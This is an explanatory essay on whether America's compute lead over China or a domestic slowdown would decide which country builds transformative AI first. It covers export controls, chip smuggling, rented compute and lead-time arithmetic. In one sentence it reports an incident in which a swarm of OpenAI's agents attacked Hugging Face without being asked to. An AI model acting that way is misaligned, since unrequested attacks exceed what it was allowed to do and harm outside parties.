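# Would a compute lead or a domestic slowdown decide which country builds transformative AI first?

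## What does it mean to build transformative AI first, and what could decide it?

The United States and China build the most capable AI systems in the world, and many American politicians and executives describe the two countries as running a race. They usually mean a race to build some form of transformative AI, which is AI able to change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. For now, the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by about six months, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. That lead began to matter in practice in 2026, because American laboratories paused some of their training and the heads of two of them called for slower progress. The usual objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States.

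### The terms

No transformative AI exists yet. In his widely read 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes it as billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians working day and night, perhaps with the economy growing by tens of percent a year. He calls this superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Others speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Some of these terms require more capable AI than others, but people who discuss a race use all of them for its goal.

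Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, some more powerful than others, so analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A data centre with 1,000 chips that each do twice the work of an H100 has 2,000 H100-equivalents.

Export controls are the US rules that limit which chips and chip-making machines companies may sell to China or let Chinese firms use. The Biden administration issued a broad set in October 2022, and the rules are still changing. Data centres elsewhere in Asia had been renting Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, and in late 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the terms for doing so. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Chinese laboratory Zhipu has delayed its releases as a result.

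The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the laboratories that build them. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led public models with 65 points on the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Tom's Hardware reports a score of 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Distillation is training one model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A follower can also read published ideas, buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price, or steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls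 all of these "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another.

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research. Most of that research is software work, so a model that writes and tests code on its own can help build its successor. When each generation helps build the next, people call the process recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this is "starting to happen" across the industry, including at his own company.

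### From "but China" to pacing

The argument that restricting AI would help China predates ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of researchers and executives. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said a pause would "simply benefit China", the South China Morning Post reported. He wanted the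 companies to meet and discuss guardrails instead.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that China could contend for the lead by building power plants faster and stealing American algorithms. He also argued that a healthy lead would give the United States room for caution. It could, for example, hold back for six months at the most dangerous stage to make sure its systems were safe, which it could not do with a lead of only two months. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days of the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader was speaking of AI's "Sputnik moment". In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander took the race as given in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and estimated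 that the safety bills then under discussion would add perhaps 1–2% to the cost of training a model. With a tenfold advantage in compute, the United States could still train a model about 9.8 times the size of China's best. Selling China advanced chips, by contrast, could cut the advantage to around twofold.

Alexander's calculations covered disclosure rules and safety tests. He conceded that much stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and guessed that this could happen around the time China solves its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. Proposals for rules that strong came within a year, while China was still short of chips. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Amodei's essay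 followed in September. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because of the speed of research automation and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, thought the two American camps both wanted to contain China. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, while still insisting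 that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### First to do what?

People in this debate use "first" in three senses, often without noticing when they move from one to another.

Building transformative AI first can mean being the first country to train a transformative system. Aschenbrenner and Amodei mainly have this sense in mind, and it is the closest to what the usual figures measure, since "six months behind" compares the best models on each side. Even in this sense, the date is hard to establish because American laboratories often keep their strongest models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk. A comparison of public releases therefore probably understates their lead.

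A country can also be first to deploy such systems widely. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The Chinese government's plans also point to deployment, though mostly at home. According to Brookings, its "AI Plus" initiative aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. A country could easily be first to deploy these systems widely without being first to train them. Alexander imagines an American GPT-7 that sits in a data centre answering questions while a Chinese equivalent of GPT-6 helps to run schools, optimise factories and pilot drones.

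The third sense of being first is turning AI into lasting power before any other country does, and this is the sense that makes the race sound so grave. Officials under Biden spoke of a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let whoever reached AGI first keep its dominance. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such an advantage is available. They argue that weapons technology has always spread and that AI spreads faster, so the only lasting win would be to disable the rival permanently, by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research, or by a threat of annihilation credible enough to force submission.

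Falling behind for a while may be dangerous even in a race without a finish line. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, a reply to the 2023 pause letter, agree with Arbel and Tokson that AI has no clear endpoint but draw nearly the opposite lesson. Their model is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, in which either side could always build another battleship and neither could safely be weaker at any moment. They fear that if China drew level and expected to fall back again, its leaders might move against Taiwan while they still had the chance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that an overwhelming American lead could also make Beijing think its chance was running out. Arbel and Tokson therefore differ from Prasad and Welch less over the shape of the race than in their guesses about what a government would do with a temporary advantage.

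Much of the confusion comes from using evidence about one sense of "first" to argue about another. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, calls the result the "but China" bundle. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people cite as a sign that it will win. But industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power, and the supply of advanced chips and memory currently limits its AI companies. Qian concludes that cheap electricity matters little to whether the United States could slow down for a time. That seems right for training over the next year or two, but less obviously right for which country deploys AI most widely over a decade.

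### When a few months matter

How much a lead of some months is worth depends on how much progress fits into those months.

If AI is like most earlier technologies, building it first won't matter much. In another Astral Codex Ten essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argues that electricity, the car and the computer made a few inventors and founders rich but hardly moved the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country slightly behind had no bomb at all, rather than a slightly worse one. He thinks most AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has a somewhat worse version.

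Research automation could change this by speeding up military progress. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would be worth more than five years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would match the 20- to 30-year advantage that, by his account, allowed the American-led coalition to defeat Iraq's army in 100 hours of ground war in 1991, with 292 coalition dead. He adds that if the acceleration is sharp enough, only months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

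Arbel and Tokson give reasons to expect less. They argue that returns to research usually diminish, that AI models improve by ever smaller amounts for each extra unit of resources, and that hardware and electricity would set limits that better software cannot remove. They add that a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. But a country that enters the same process six months late may stay six months late, and the outcome would then depend on whether the leader can do something irreversible in that time. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might be enough. Arbel and Tokson reply that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, which puts them largely out of a hacker's reach.

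Alexander complains that many people treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone asks for safety rules, but as a winner-take-all race when someone suggests a delay. Sacks comes close to doing this. He has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", which is true if self-improving AI is near, but hard to reconcile with defining victory as market share. If self-improving AI is near, developers would also have less time to check that their systems do what they want. Amodei reports that progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026, which makes this scenario more likely than it looked when Alexander wrote. But this is one executive's account, and a speed-up does not show that runaway self-improvement will follow.

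### Lead and relative speed

Who is ahead later depends on the lead now and on how fast each country moves from here. Suppose one "step" is the progress that the frontier makes in a month at today's pace. Call the gap between the two countries G, the leader's speed a and the laggard's speed b, both in steps per month. After T months the gap is

G(T) = G(0) + (a − b) × T

and the lead in time, the number of months the laggard needs to reach what the leader can do today, is the gap divided by b.

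In an invented example, the leading country is six steps ahead and both countries move at one step a month, so the lead is six months. If the leader then drops to half speed for ten months while the laggard keeps its pace, the gap shrinks to one step, and two more months would close it. But if the laggard had been relying on the leader's work, and its own speed falls to three-quarters of a step a month, the gap after those ten months is still three and a half steps, which would take the laggard more than four and a half months to cover. The size of the lead therefore cannot settle the argument by itself, because a slowdown in the leading country changes that country's speed and may also change the laggard's.

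Relative speed in turn depends on compute, copying and domestic slowdowns. More compute lets a country train larger models and run more experiments. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. Copying speeds up the country that is behind, and it doesn't require theft. OpenAI didn't disclose how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the model's release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. A domestic slowdown is anything inside a country that holds progress below what its resources allow. Pacing would be a deliberate slowdown, while others are unintended, such as the years that American power projects spend waiting for permits. Aschenbrenner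 thought the Chinese Communist Party might come to see AI as a threat to itself and stifle it with rules, but he didn't think this could be relied on.

Research automation complicates the formula because it makes a country's speed depend on its progress so far. If better models do more of the research, the leading country speeds up first, and a gap that would have stayed constant widens without anyone deciding to go faster.

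## How much more compute does the United States have than China?

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 5 to 1 to about 16 to 1, mostly because analysts count different things. A chip can be in one country, have an owner from a second and a user from a third. For example, the Chinese company Tencent has a deal to rent advanced chips from the American company Oracle, according to 80,000 Hours. An analyst counting by owner would assign those chips to the United States, while one counting by user would assign them to China.

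### What the ratios count

The research institute Epoch AI uses customs records to count chips by location. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute that chipmakers have sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1 with China's own chips counted in its share. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only large clusters of chips and put the shares at about 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1. Because the methods differ, we can't use the two ratios to measure how fast the gap has grown.

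Counting by owner gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and other American companies own chips too. Two ratios that come up in arguments about pacing also compare the countries' total compute. Scott Alexander gave a ratio of 10 to 1 in November 2025, and the research group Forethought gave about 9 to 1 in October 2026.

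The gap between the leading laboratories is wider than the national gap. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 16 to 1, based on the compute that the top laboratories on each side can use, including what they rent. 80,000 Hours gives the same ratio for the two countries, but it fits the laboratories better, since counts of national compute give a much lower ratio.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. All the AI chips in China were equivalent to roughly 2 million H100s at the time, so OpenAI alone had nearly as much compute as the whole country. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of the smaller Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu,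 combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The ratio between the two countries' total compute can differ from the ratio between their laboratories' compute, because most AI chips aren't used for frontier models. The five American laboratories probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but probably used more than half of that for cloud customers and tasks such as recommending content.

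This means a government could narrow the laboratory gap without buying more chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China gathers two-thirds of its compute into one national project. Two-thirds of China's stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Anthropic had and less than OpenAI had. But the chips came from different makers and were spread across many sites, so using them for a single training run would have been difficult, and the companies that already relied on them would have lost access to them.

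All these figures depend on the H100-equivalent, which compares the peak speeds of chips and leaves out memory, software and how well chips work together. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, has much less mature software than Nvidia, so its chips probably do less work than their ratings suggest. But the speed of many of the calculations a model makes when answering users depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. The American advantage may therefore be smaller for running models than for training them.

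### Where China gets its compute

Compute rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures reported in the Hindustan Times. The rest, a little over half, is legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

China's legal access to Nvidia's chips has opened and closed several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export rules. China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the Commerce Department restricted the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the much stronger H200, but Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year. Gamers and designers usually buy these cards, which fall just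 under the export limits.

Smuggling is harder to measure, and Epoch estimated it in two ways. It first used indictments and news reports about chips that had gone missing or left legitimate supply chains. These cases added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Almost nine-tenths of that came from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. For its second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each seemed to handle.

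The estimate based on missing chips had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on dealers had a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress estimated a lower share, a fifth, but it included rented compute in China's total and Epoch did not. Without rented compute, the Institute's share rises to a little over a quarter, well within Epoch's range.

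Uncertainty about smuggling could explain most of the disagreement over how much more compute the United States has than China. China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production, and smuggled chips bring its total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide. If 72% of those were in the United States, it had between about 5 and nearly 10 times as much compute as China.

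Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Wong reported in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 to move American AI chips in or out of the country. Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours, though smugglers may have found other routes.

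US export rules didn't clearly stop Chinese customers from renting advanced chips abroad. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, prohibited sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether this covered selling the chips' computing power as a service. Data centres serving Chinese customers multiplied, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips and planned to fly home with the finished model.

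If Chinese companies rent a quarter of their compute abroad, they can use about a third more than China itself contains. Adding the rented compute to China's total in Epoch's count by location would reduce the ratio of US to Chinese compute from 7 to between 5 and 6.

### Why China can't make enough chips itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the gap in compute is far larger, with Huawei at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia at 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch's uncertainty range. This comparison leaves out other American designs, such as Google's TPUs. Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Huawei is expected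 to make in the whole year. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio between the two countries' total output at about 50 to 1.

Huawei's first problem is that China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Huawei therefore depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with older machines that can print very fine patterns only by going over the same layer several times. This slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits about 224 million. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines before 2030.

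SMIC's older process also makes large chips expensive, because more of them fail. Manufacturers call the share that works the yield. If defects fall at random across the silicon, the yield is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the piece of silicon. Suppose D is 0.3, an invented figure. A piece of 665 square millimetres, about the size Huawei used in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, would work about 14% of the time. At 400 square millimetres, the size in the newer Ascend 950, about 30% would work. Epoch thinks Huawei chose the smaller size for this reason. Many of the larger pieces had reportedly come from TSMC, but Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC.

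The tightest limit at present is memory. A processor sits idle unless data reaches it quickly, so the leading AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips on top of one another. American rules have barred its sale to China since December 2024. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how the company has coped:

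| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower conventional memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. The 950PR works with slower memory because Huawei designed it for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic than writing the reply. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year.

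Epoch forecasts that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply will fall from 73 times to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia would also get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. These two gaps multiply to about 100, so Huawei would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia if it used only Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would make only about 11% as much.

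The bank UBS estimates that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% last year. This is a share of the Chinese market only, so it could rise even while China falls further behind in total compute.

### The November 2026 rules on rented compute

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on what it calls remote access to chips. It took effect three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). OpenAI used more than 2,000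 times that much compute at the end of 2025.

BIS tried to close the obvious loopholes in the threshold. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that share their work count as one, and renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the threshold. The rule also covers chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for a Chinese customer above the threshold. Centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

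Suppliers must check who their customers' customers are. If a data centre won't provide the information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, although recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. BIS also placed new limits on foundries and packaging companies that handle advanced chips for designers it hasn't approved, which should make it harder for Huawei to get chips from abroad.

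The legal basis is open to challenge. BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since its 2023 rule. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought the law had to change.

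Chinese companies have already reported some effects. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come late, the Hindustan Times reports. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its compute shortage could get worse over the next two years, and the company will train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Zhipu has delayed releases. Data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. These reports come from the first weeks of a 90-day transition, so they mostly show what companies expect.

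The large companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, first claim on the best Chinese ones, and income from other businesses. But start-ups such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot lose money and need to keep releasing new models to attract investors, so a long delay could threaten their survival.

Chinese companies could work around the rule in several ways. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, thinks middlemen might lease compute in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, according to the Hindustan Times. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland. The rule also exempts the recommender systems that shops and social media companies use. Many of the same chips can train a language model, so inspectors may struggle to tell the uses apart. A company could also rent fewer than 750 H100s at each of many unconnected sites, which might be enough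 to serve users but wouldn't replace a large training cluster.

Smuggling could grow as renting becomes harder, although on 30 November Nvidia announced technology to track the location of its chips. If enforcement worked perfectly and nothing replaced the lost compute, China would lose nearly a quarter of its supply. The ratio of US to Chinese usable compute, now between 5 and 6 to 1 on Epoch's location count, would then return to about 7 to 1.

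### Can cheap electricity make up for fewer chips?

China has far more electricity than the United States, so it could in principle run more chips and tolerate less efficient ones. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy but the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. The electricity argument depends on whether China's energy can make up for its weakness in chips.

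China's electricity supply helps it to use inferior chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, which provide as much compute as about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with roughly 900 for OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Huawei therefore needs about twice as much power for the same work, and China has enough electricity to provide it.

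But China can only run the chips it has, so more power stations wouldn't by themselves give it more compute. At Horinger's rate, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, about what OpenAI alone had a year earlier. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* that China's energy could become critical if its chip supply increases, whether through imports or its own production. Until then, electricity is more likely to narrow the gap by holding back the United States. If American data centres had to wait years for power, their owners might leave chips idle or install them abroad.

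### What could change the ratio by 2030

Epoch AI estimates that the total compute of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. China's supply has to grow at a similar rate to keep the ratio of US to Chinese compute steady, and on current trends it probably won't. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures of performance in July 2025, though they didn't expect China to overtake. Epoch now expects Nvidia's lead in compute per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times next year.

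Washington could reverse this by selling China more chips. Under the terms it announced in January 2026, Chinese companies could get 890,000 H200s, according to a Center for a New American Security report that Ostrovsky cites. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so those chips would provide roughly as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026. Three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 is now two generations old but still useful for frontier work. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of that generation, the Institute for Progress found.

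Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and copying American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in tighter rules, but Epoch's figures also suggest that the supply of foreign chips will matter more before 2030 than Huawei's domestic production.

The gap between laboratories could follow a different course. OpenAI has been increasing its compute about fourfold a year and the world about threefold, so the leading American laboratories' share of the total has been growing. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% of it within five years. Well before then, they would have to slow down or persuade investors to build far more. Spending on AI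 chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, so a financial setback in the United States could reduce the ratio of American to Chinese compute even if China's chip industry made no progress.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits. The first Ascend chip to use it should arrive in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship a chip with stacked layers in 2028, and TSMC will make it on a much more advanced process.

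## How much of a lead does extra compute buy?

According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The average gap is much smaller than the American advantage in compute would suggest. What would happen if the United States slowed down depends partly on why the gap is this small.

### How to measure a lead in months

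AI tests go out of date quickly because a test that is hard for one generation of models is often easy for the next. Epoch therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, explains the method. The researchers estimate a capability for every model and a difficulty for every test on the same scale, so they can compare models that nobody has run on the same tests.

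The lead is roughly the time a Chinese laboratory takes to match an American model's score. In July 2025, for example, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3, a level OpenAI's o3 had already passed with 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, so Alibaba was seven months behind the announcement and little more than three months behind the release. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the Qwen model's score also runs from 141.9 to 148.4, and the top of that range would have put it level with the best American models at the time. An average over several years is more reliable than any one comparison.

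The result also depends on when the gap is measured. The best Chinese score hardly moved for the rest of 2025, so by December China was eight months behind o3's release. The gap shrinks again whenever a strong Chinese model comes out. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its test results seemed to put it level with both, but scaling01 argued in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a closer look at the tests didn't support this.

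Most other measurements put the lag at four to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed American models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include most of the leading Chinese models. A later Epoch comparison of GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 found a lag of six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware.

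Stanford's AI Index seems to show a much smaller gap, with the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), but that percentage means little. It comes from ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, and these ratings have no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Many of the questions people ask on Arena are also too easy to separate the best models.

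RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. In December, Chinese models were still almost nine points behind on Epoch's index.

Epoch's figure is based on release dates, so it leaves out the time that American laboratories keep their strongest models in-house. Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven, for a total of nine. The two months are ChinaTalk's guess, but o3 was released almost four months after it was announced, which suggests the guess isn't too high.

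A lead of the same number of months also now means a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a country that stayed seven months behind throughout would have fallen further behind in capability.

### From compute to months

A simple rule converts a compute advantage into time. Suppose American laboratories have R times as much compute as Chinese ones, and both know the same methods. Suppose also that the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. Effective compute combines the number and power of the chips with improvements in how well laboratories use them. Chinese laboratories can then do today what American ones could do when they had one Rth of their present effective compute. The lead in years is the time that the frontier takes to grow R-fold:

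lead = ln(R) / ln(g)

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. Under the rule, the frontier's effective compute would have to grow about 13-fold a year (g ≈ 13) for this estimate to hold.

The figure of 13 is an inference, not an assumption the Institute made. The Institute started from how much capabilities have risen with compute in the past. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute measured capabilities with Epoch's index. The two approaches agree if each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points on the index. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, and if those are worth 13 months, the frontier advances by the equivalent of about 3.7 doublings a year, which is again 13-fold.

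Growth that fast is plausible. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so better methods and data would have to contribute another factor of about three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that methods are improving somewhat faster than earlier research suggested. If so, g could be higher than 13, and a given compute advantage would give a shorter lead.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a tenfold compute advantage was worth one to two years. That implies effective compute grows between 3.2-fold and tenfold a year, which is slower than the Institute's figures imply. At 13-fold growth, the same advantage would be worth only about 11 months. The table compares 13-fold growth with fivefold growth, which is within Alexander's range. The leads in the table are rough arithmetic, not published forecasts, and they don't account for copying.

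| US compute relative to China's | Lead at 13-fold growth | Lead at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| 7 times | 9 months | 14.5 months |
| 9 times | 10 months | 16 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 21 months |
| 50 times | 18 months | 29 months |

Even a large error in the estimated compute ratio changes the estimated lead by only a few months. Halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months at 13-fold growth, or about five months at fivefold growth. For a country with a 16-fold advantage, either loss would be a quarter of its lead, because 16-fold is four doublings and halving its compute removes one.

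The rule works best with the ratio between laboratories, since they train the models. It also assumes that a laboratory's compute determines how good its models are, but some laboratories waste a lot of it. xAI trained Grok 3 with about five times as much compute as OpenAI probably used for GPT-5, according to estimates in Epoch AI's data, but Grok 3 scored 11 points lower. Grok 3 was also about six months older, which accounts for some of the difference.

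### What copying is worth

If compute should give the United States a 13-month lead, the seven-month lead Epoch measures is about six months shorter than expected. ChinaTalk's adjustment for release dates would reduce this shortfall to about four months. The most common explanation for the shortfall is distillation.

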